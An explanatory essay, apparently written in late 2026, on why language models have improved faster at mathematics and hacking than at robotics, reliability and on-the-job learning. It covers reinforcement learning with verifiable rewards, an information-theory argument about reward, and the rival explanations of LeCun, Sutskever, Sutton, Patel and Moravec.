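Stanford HAI's AI Index calls uneven skill "jagged intelligence." Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model in the 2026 Index scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people.

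The models' mistakes were also larger. The Decoder reported that when ClockBench appeared in 2025, people's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In an older table from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 set to reason at length scored 11.1%.

But the gap was closing fast, since the best score at launch had been 13.3%. Nobody seems to have published a ClockBench score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the 50.1% figure may already be out of date.

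Asking a model to count letters is a well-known trick that no longer works on reasoning models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't process the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first (omitting one E in the paper's printed example) and gets the right answer, 1. Even earlier, GPT-3 correctly answered many of the questions Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's errors.

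These examples are poor evidence of a permanent limit. The tasks are called easy because they are easy for people, who have eyes and years of practice with clocks, and a pocket calculator's abilities are also uneven by that standard. Uneven skill is a practical problem because people infer what someone can do from what they have already seen them do. An employer could safely assume that an Olympiad medallist can tell the time, but the same assumption about a model could be wrong.

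### Separate verdicts

The fair comparison for hallucination is a professional who answers from memory and is free to say "I don't know". Nobody has published a result for such professionals on AA-Omniscience, so any verdict is partly a judgement. As of December 2026, the claim *holds in a weaker form*. Marcus was right that hallucinations would continue, and even Argon states some falsehoods. But when the best models can't answer correctly, they now usually decline or give a partial answer, which Fable 5.1 does much less often. A model with Fable's 68% accuracy and Argon's 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on only about one question in 80, which would be strong evidence that the claim no longer holds.

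The claim about uneven skill holds, but the clock score is too old to support it alone. More recent evidence comes from November's simulated humanoid tests, in which the best model mastered the toy piano but no model managed the laundry. Poor hand control may explain some of that failure. A better test would use a fixed list of a hundred varied tasks that nearly every adult can do, keep it secret until the next models are released, and report the worst results as well as the average.

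## Why mathematics and reasoning improved faster

Language models' skills are uneven, and mathematics has turned out to be their strongest area. Around 2021, OpenAI researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist days. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

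Astra's score comes from a corrected set of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so Astra apparently solved 40 of the other 41. The faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but even if the first models had lost a point on each of the 19, the best score would still have been under 45%.

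OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. The access doesn't seem to have helped its models much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

### Practice with an automatic marker

The usual explanation is that mathematics suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give a pretrained model a problem with a known answer, such as 17 × 23. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 391 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

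Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the right attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable, in proportion to those differences. Some versions also divide the differences by how much the rewards vary. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developers then repeat the process with the updated model and other problems.

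Because the program checks only the final answer, nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. The model can develop its own ways of working, and in practice learns to write long chains of intermediate steps. Raschka (2025) explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that the method took off in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. Earlier methods relied on people to write answers or compare the model's replies, which is expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, compared with roughly $5 million for the final training run of the model R1 was built on.

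Marking only the answer gives full marks to a lucky attempt with bad reasoning, and can give none to a sound attempt with its answer in the wrong format. DeepSeek also tried scoring the intermediate steps, but found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computing.

### What mathematics supplies

The most important advantage of mathematics is that work can be checked automatically. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is either right or wrong. Proofs are harder to check because many different ones can be correct, but mathematicians can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

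On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he developed with Claude, ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organizations certified it the next day, although no human yet fully understood it.

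A Lean check can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. People have to check that, and also that the code matches any paper published with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

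Some research has no Lean version. OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

A model can also easily restart a mathematics problem, since a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up. Practice is almost unlimited, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a program can create new exercises by changing the numbers in old ones. Problems range in difficulty from school arithmetic to open research questions, so developers can usually find some that the current model solves about half the time.

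Finally, a mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed first. In October 2026, OpenAI announced the results of giving an unreleased model about 4,000 maths problems. The model solved at least 372 of them, or about 9%, using an average of about three hours of computing per solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A 9% success rate would be disastrous in payroll work, but here the failures used up only computing time.

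Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with machine-checked proofs, so people still have to separate the successes from the failures among the other 245. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

### How much one attempt can teach

Information theory limits how much a model can learn from a pass-or-fail reward. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is:

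H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a success rate of 1 in 100, this gives:

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 88 |

Patel uses this formula to explain why the method needs a model that is already fairly good. An untrained model choosing from 100,000 tokens would guess the right one about once in 100,000 tries, so almost every result would be an uninformative failure. Pretraining avoids the problem by supplying the correct token every time.

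Pretraining gives feedback on every token. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord calculates that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

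Mathematics can tolerate this because attempts are easy to run side by side. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts and needs 1,000 bits to learn a skill, which means about 12,400 attempts. The 1,000 bits and the times below are invented, but they show the difference:

| Kind of attempt | Time for one | Total time | What would make it 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 10 minutes | 2,070 hours | 1,000 copies of the model |
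| Robot task, including resetting the scene | 3 minutes | 620 hours | 1,000 robots, each with its own room |
| Business project | 1 month | 1,030 years | 1,000 separate clients |

The robot's attempts are shorter than the mathematician's, so length isn't the main difference. A developer can rent more computers for an afternoon, but more robots need rooms, repairs and people to reset them. On month-long projects, Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Even 1,000 clients at once would mean waiting a year.

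However, the method works much better than this argument suggests. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, says that models can make strong gains in as few as ten updates. He argues this is because the few bits in the reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns other things, such as which of several words a writer happened to choose.

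Millidge also considers training a model to copy its own successful attempts. The model then gets feedback on every token, but it improves less than it does with a pass-or-fail reward. He calls his account speculative, but this comparison is a good reason not to measure how much skill a model gains by the number of bits of feedback it receives. The model still needs a good starting point, and Millidge agrees that it couldn't learn language from scratch with a pass-or-fail reward.

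Improving a model's existing skills may produce abilities that look new. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. This helps explain why long reasoning improved so quickly even though the training depends on skills the model already had.

### The conditions and the five limits

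Five conditions help language models improve at mathematics: answers can be checked automatically, problems can be restarted instantly, practice is unlimited, problems come in graded levels of difficulty, and a model can try many times and keep one success. At least one of these conditions is missing in each area where critics identified a limit.

| Limit | Main condition missing | Why it is missing |
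|---|---|---|
| Poor sample efficiency | Unlimited practice | The claim is about learning from little practice, so extra practice hides the weakness without removing it. |
| No lasting learning after release | Unlimited practice and an automatic check | A customer may make a correction only once, and no program can confirm that it was right. |
| Weak manipulation | Instant restart and unlimited practice | Someone has to reset the scene, and equipment wears out. |
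| Brittle work on long tasks | Automatic check and instant restart | A client has to judge the result, and another attempt may take weeks. |
| Uneven reliability | Freedom to keep one success | The customer gets the first answer, right or wrong. |

The last two rows of the earlier table show a second problem with reliability. Once a model succeeds 99% of the time, each result carries as little information as it did when the model failed 99% of the time. At a 99.9% success rate, it takes 88 attempts to get one bit of information. Oxford AIGI notes that this could make it difficult to train models to succeed more than 99% of the time, as many practical jobs require. This lack of information is also one plausible reason accuracy has risen faster than reliability in the Princeton tests.

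Developers can create some of the missing conditions. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments that teach models tasks such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He doubts that this can cover most jobs, because so much of the work is specific to one company or even one day.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel objects that it wouldn't be worth building one training system for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, when a person can learn each task on the job.

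### Cases that could refute the explanation

An explanation like this is easy to fit to known results, so it helps to look for cases where it could fail, such as hacking. A simulated break-in has most of the advantages of mathematics, because the attack either works or doesn't and a developer can quickly restore the target. If the explanation is right, models should have improved rapidly at hacking.

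OpenAI tested models on software flaws from the previous three months, to reduce the chance that the flaws were in their training data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These are OpenAI's own results, and hacking is close enough to programming that it isn't a very independent test.

Persuasion is harder to explain this way. No program can tell whether an argument has really changed someone's mind, and nobody can make a listener forget one attempt before trying another. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money.

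Developers could train models to persuade by using donations as a reward, but each attempt would need a new person. Pretraining probably matters more for persuasion, since the text contains many arguments, advertisements and appeals. A persuader can also fail with most people and still do well on average. So models can become excellent at tasks that have no automatic check. But the study measured how persuasive AI was, not how quickly it had improved, so it is weaker evidence about why mathematics improved faster.

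Coding seems to be another counter-example, because it has automatic tests but models still write code that is hard to maintain. Patel asks how models can be world-class at programming contests and still leave obvious bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). He suggests the reward can't distinguish a general way of thinking from quickly matching a type of problem to a familiar solution. The matching turns up more often in the model's attempts, so training strengthens it.

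Another, simpler explanation is that tests check what a program does now, not whether another programmer will be able to change it next year. That fits the evidence that agents' code gets worse as they keep extending it, so the explanation still holds if we say exactly what the tests check. But this defence is risky, because almost any failure can be blamed on something the tests left out.

OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra allows a rough check across several kinds of work. The last column shows the share of Sol's gap to 100% that Astra closed.

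| Test | Kind of work | Sol | Astra | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Mathematics with exact answers | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 35% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical answers graded by another model | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |

The first three rows fit the explanation, but DeepSWE fits less well because programming tasks usually have tests that software can run. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and four selected rows can't establish a general pattern.

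Software can check a proof, but not whether a question was worth asking, so the explanation predicts that models will be better at solving problems than at choosing them. Zvi thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, though he expects that to change fairly soon. In an open letter, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies risked closing off lines of research without producing new questions or techniques. Their warning fits the prediction only loosely, because OpenAI asked its model to solve existing problems.

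### What the conditions don't explain

Some of what models learn from mathematics may carry over to other work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that a single mistake can ruin a long proof, so a model that proves theorems has to find and fix its own errors. He says OpenAI's training methods are general and expects other sciences to benefit.

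The record so far suggests caution about how far this will go. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be just another benchmark, and three years later Patel agreed that Sanderson was right.

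The conditions explain the order of progress quite well. Models advanced quickly in mathematics, contest programming and hacking, which meet most of the conditions, while home robots and freelance projects meet fewer and remain difficult. It is much harder to say how much of the progress came from training on verifiable rewards, because companies were also improving pretraining and giving models more time to think, and OpenAI hasn't released data on which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve.

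The conditions also don't explain why models need so much practice. A student can learn a new kind of problem from a few examples, and Patel points out that people need very little training to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. The person and the robot's own model use the same arms and cameras, so poor hardware can't be the whole reason for the difference. In mathematics, developers can make up for slow learning with more attempts, but the slow learning needs another explanation, which could be the architecture or the way developers train it.

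## Missing architecture or missing training: the rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why language models need so much practice and why the other limits have lasted. LeCun blames the architecture, meaning how the network is built and what it predicts. Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel think the problem is how models learn. Others, including people at the leading companies, expect more data, practice and effort to be enough to overcome the limits. Moravec's paradox is an older explanation, in which the pattern comes from evolution.

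### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts the result of an action:

current state + action → next state

A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several movements and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal, even in a new situation. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun argues that a pure language model can't search for an answer this way, so its makers have to train it for each situation, and there are always more situations than they can cover.

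He doesn't want to predict every pixel of a video either, because most of the detail is unpredictable. Scientists ignore such detail. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without the position of a single molecule. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to learn what to ignore. One network, the encoder E, reduces a scene to a list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, forecasts the list for the next scene. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

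error = distance between P(E(scene now), action) and E(next scene)

For a film of a car passing a tree, the encoder's numbers should capture the car's speed and leave out the fluttering leaves. The main difficulty is preventing collapse, in which the encoder produces the same numbers for every scene and the predictions are always right but useless.

Before 2026, LeCun's view implied that language models would stay poor at planning and at understanding the physical world. The lack of capable home robots still fits that prediction, but results on ARC-AGI-3 fit it less well. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra worked out how the game responded to its actions and wrote a program that used this to plan. LeCun could reply that a program did the searching and that a grid of coloured squares is much simpler than a kitchen. Still, a language model with ordinary tools did some of the things he says require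 a different architecture.

Earlier experiments on whether a token predictor can form a world model had mixed results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a small model that researchers trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, but its internal activity came to represent the board. Good predictions aren't proof of a good world model, though. In a more recent study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes.

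LeCun hasn't softened his view. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in September that language models aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence. A language model that could do the housework a ten-year-old can do, in unfamiliar homes, would be strong evidence against him. So would a JEPA system that did no better than a language model given similar amounts of data and practice.

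### What world-model systems have achieved

According to Transformer, Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's architecture, has controlled a robot that moved specific objects on command, including ones it hadn't seen before. This is a success at generalizing, but it doesn't show an advantage over language models, because Astra and Claude have also moved objects with real robot arms.

Earlier JEPA models predicted an average of the possible outcomes, a weakness that a preprint by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun deals with. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will be after steering left, but the boat ends up two metres further downstream. To work out where the boat would have been after steering right, the method adds the same two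 metres to the model's prediction for that choice.

Adding the effects of steering and the current works over short periods because each effect grows in proportion to time, while the interaction between them grows with time squared. Halving the period halves each effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so the sum becomes more accurate. The model can use the correction without retraining, but estimating one current is different from remembering a lesson for next month's work.

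World models have yet to show an advantage on long tasks. Transformer notes that planning with them is limited to fairly short, specific tasks for now. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with simple actions such as walking and jumping.

None of these results shows a world-model system doing better than language models on any of the five limits. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because the systems are young. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called them "sort of GPT-2 equivalents," and GPT-2 failed many questions that GPT-3 could answer. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, but in September it was still researching and building and had announced no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

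World models could also succeed while proving LeCun only half right. Germanidis, in *Runway*, describes Praxis-1, a robot model that his video company announced on 30 September 2026. Runway first trains the model on large amounts of video, then adapts it to control robots. But the company's approach relies on generating pixels, which LeCun considers the wrong thing to predict. If Praxis-1 did well in homes, that would support learning from video but not JEPA.

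### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to something different. He compares two students in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first, with even more practice.

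Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, because they quickly learn mathematics and programming, which their distant ancestors did not practice. Evolution might still explain why people need so little practice at seeing and walking, which animals have done for hundreds of millions of years. This is a good argument, though programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning and remembering a sequence of steps.

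*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that scaling models up 100-fold would help but wouldn't transform what they can do. Models improved a lot in 2026, but companies also changed their training methods and harnesses, so we can't tell what scale alone would have done. Opus 5's weak result on the unfamiliar Witness puzzles fits his view, but Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 games that share few mechanics with the public ones fits it less well.

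The clearest evidence against Sutskever would be a model that was trained on one narrow skill and became much better at unrelated work, as he expects of the second student. He believes someone can close the gap, since people prove that such learning is possible, but he declined to say how. He also said that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

### Sutton on learning from consequences

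Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation instead of what will happen if it acts. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argues that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world, and that without a goal, no answer is better than another. He also points out that the model's weights don't change when a user replies in an unexpected way.

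Patel objected that models do notice mistakes, for example when they abandon one approach to a mathematics problem and try another. Sutton replied that they don't really predict what will happen next, so nothing that happens can surprise them. Patel later asked why reinforcement learning couldn't extend language models' success in mathematics to other fields. Sutton answered that a system can calculate the consequences of a step in mathematics but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from experience. That distinction fits what has happened since. But his objection that language models lack goals applies mainly to pretraining, because training on verifiable rewards gives a model a goal.

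Sutton's own method, temporal-difference learning, shows how a system can learn before it knows the final result. It keeps an estimate of how well things are going and corrects it at each step. If no reward arrives in between, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 70%. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for the earlier position rises from 50% to 52%. The 20-point increase also rewards the capture before the game ends. Sutskever thinks similar estimates could make language models' training more efficient, but that the models could learn the same things more slowly without them.

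Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that depend on human text. That hasn't happened. Companies moved toward his view in 2026 by using more reinforcement learning, but they applied it to language models, which he rejects as a starting point. David Silver, his former student, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to use no human data. The company has no product yet, according to Transformer.

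In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when the network learns something new. They would also keep adding new, randomly initialized units, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Javed thinks a developer would have to train a new model this way from the beginning, because the network must also learn the learning speeds.

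If this worked in a large language model, it would show that the training method caused the lack of lasting learning, and LeCun could no longer cite that lack as evidence that a new architecture is needed. Sutton's view would be weaker if a model first trained on human text later learned from single corrections at work as well as a person does.

### Patel's argument from what companies train

AI companies pay for practice environments that train models in one skill after another. In his December 2025 essay, Patel argues that this makes little sense if human-like learning is near, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. In his view, either models will soon learn such skills on the job, which makes the training pointless, or they won't, which means human-level AI isn't close.

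One reply is that it's more efficient to teach a model a skill once than to have every customer's copy learn it. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. Another reply is that companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn like a person. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades.

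The argument is good evidence of what companies expect from their next few models. It is weaker evidence of what is possible, because a company with products to sell would train common skills now even if it expected a breakthrough in two years. Similarly, airlines train pilots in simulators even though pilots also learn on the job.

Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer partly fits this prediction, and Javed calls it an inefficient form of continual learning. The agents that keep notes also improved only unevenly. Patel would be wrong if a general-purpose model were deployed at a company, had to use software it had never practised with, and became as competent as a new employee after similar help.

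### The case for more data and practice

The more optimistic view is that current methods work and companies haven't yet applied them to everything. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that pretraining and a long context might make much on-the-job learning unnecessary. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less sure. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might be enough "with some innovation", but there's about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

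There is good evidence that training can achieve a lot without a new architecture. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains therefore came entirely from later training. In robotics, Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes when their model had also trained on recordings of people. If the robotics result is right, missing data explained a large part of the earlier failures.

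On this view, the limits should have shrunk as companies worked on them, and several have. Patel questions how much computing this would take, citing Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more to produce a gain like the one between GPT generations. The large improvements of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of that figure, but Ord based it on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, and later methods may use computing more efficiently.

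Sutskever raises a different problem, which is that developers may design training environments with public tests in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. It would count against the optimists if models barely improved at a skill after years of heavy spending on exactly that skill, or if their gains vanished whenever the task changed slightly.

A reader of Patel's essay suggested that training a model one skill at a time might make it a better learner if the training environments were varied enough. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on ten times as many kinds of environment, and counting how many attempts each needed to learn an unfamiliar program. If the extra variety made no difference, Patel's argument would look much stronger.

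### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could do well at things people find intellectually hard, such as board games, but struggled to see and move as well as a small child. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. People find movement easy because they inherit much of the ability. In the 2025 interview, Patel extended the idea to lasting learning, which all mammals seem to have, whereas almost no animal can do mathematics.

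The paradox predicted the contrast between mathematics and housework decades in advance, but it explains other cases less well. Vision evolved long ago, so the paradox implies that it should be hard to automate, yet neural networks were already widely used to recognize images in 2013, long before language models could do research mathematics. Office projects and payroll are recent inventions, so evolution can't directly explain why agents are unreliable at them.

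Robots that could handle any kitchen before agents could run an office would be evidence against the paradox. A robot that learned delicate hand movements from a few hours of practice, without anything like the head start evolution gives people, would be even stronger evidence. Learning them from a vast store of video wouldn't count, because the video could be making up for what people inherit.

### How the explanations fit together

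Most of these explanations can be true at once. People may have inherited useful knowledge about movement and also have a better way of learning. A new architecture may need more data before anyone can tell whether it works, and Transformer reports that some companies already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry to collect that data. Human text could also be a good place to start even if experience matters more later. In StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel compares it to fossil fuel, which isn't renewable but wasn't a dead end for civilization. He expects language models to reach human-level AI first and then build successors that work more the way Sutton imagines.

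The limits also depend on each other. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten considers an AI that learns on the job 100 times more slowly than a person. A task that takes a person five to ten demonstrations would take the AI 500 to 1,000, and few employers would be that patient. So solving forgetting wouldn't be enough without better sample efficiency. But a commenter under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model doesn't. Giving agents saved notes is an attempt at this.

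Some limits may also last because removing them isn't yet worth the trouble. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that a company with its own continually learning copy of a model would have to start over each time it upgraded to a new model. When new models arrive every few months, developers have less reason to build such copies, whether or not they know how.

Most of the critics don't think the limits are permanent for machines. LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field, and Sutskever and Sutton are building companies to close the gap. Researchers have turned away from neural networks before. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early network, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 the field had largely moved to hand-written rules. Today's language models are far larger descendants of his idea, trained with data and computers he didn't have.
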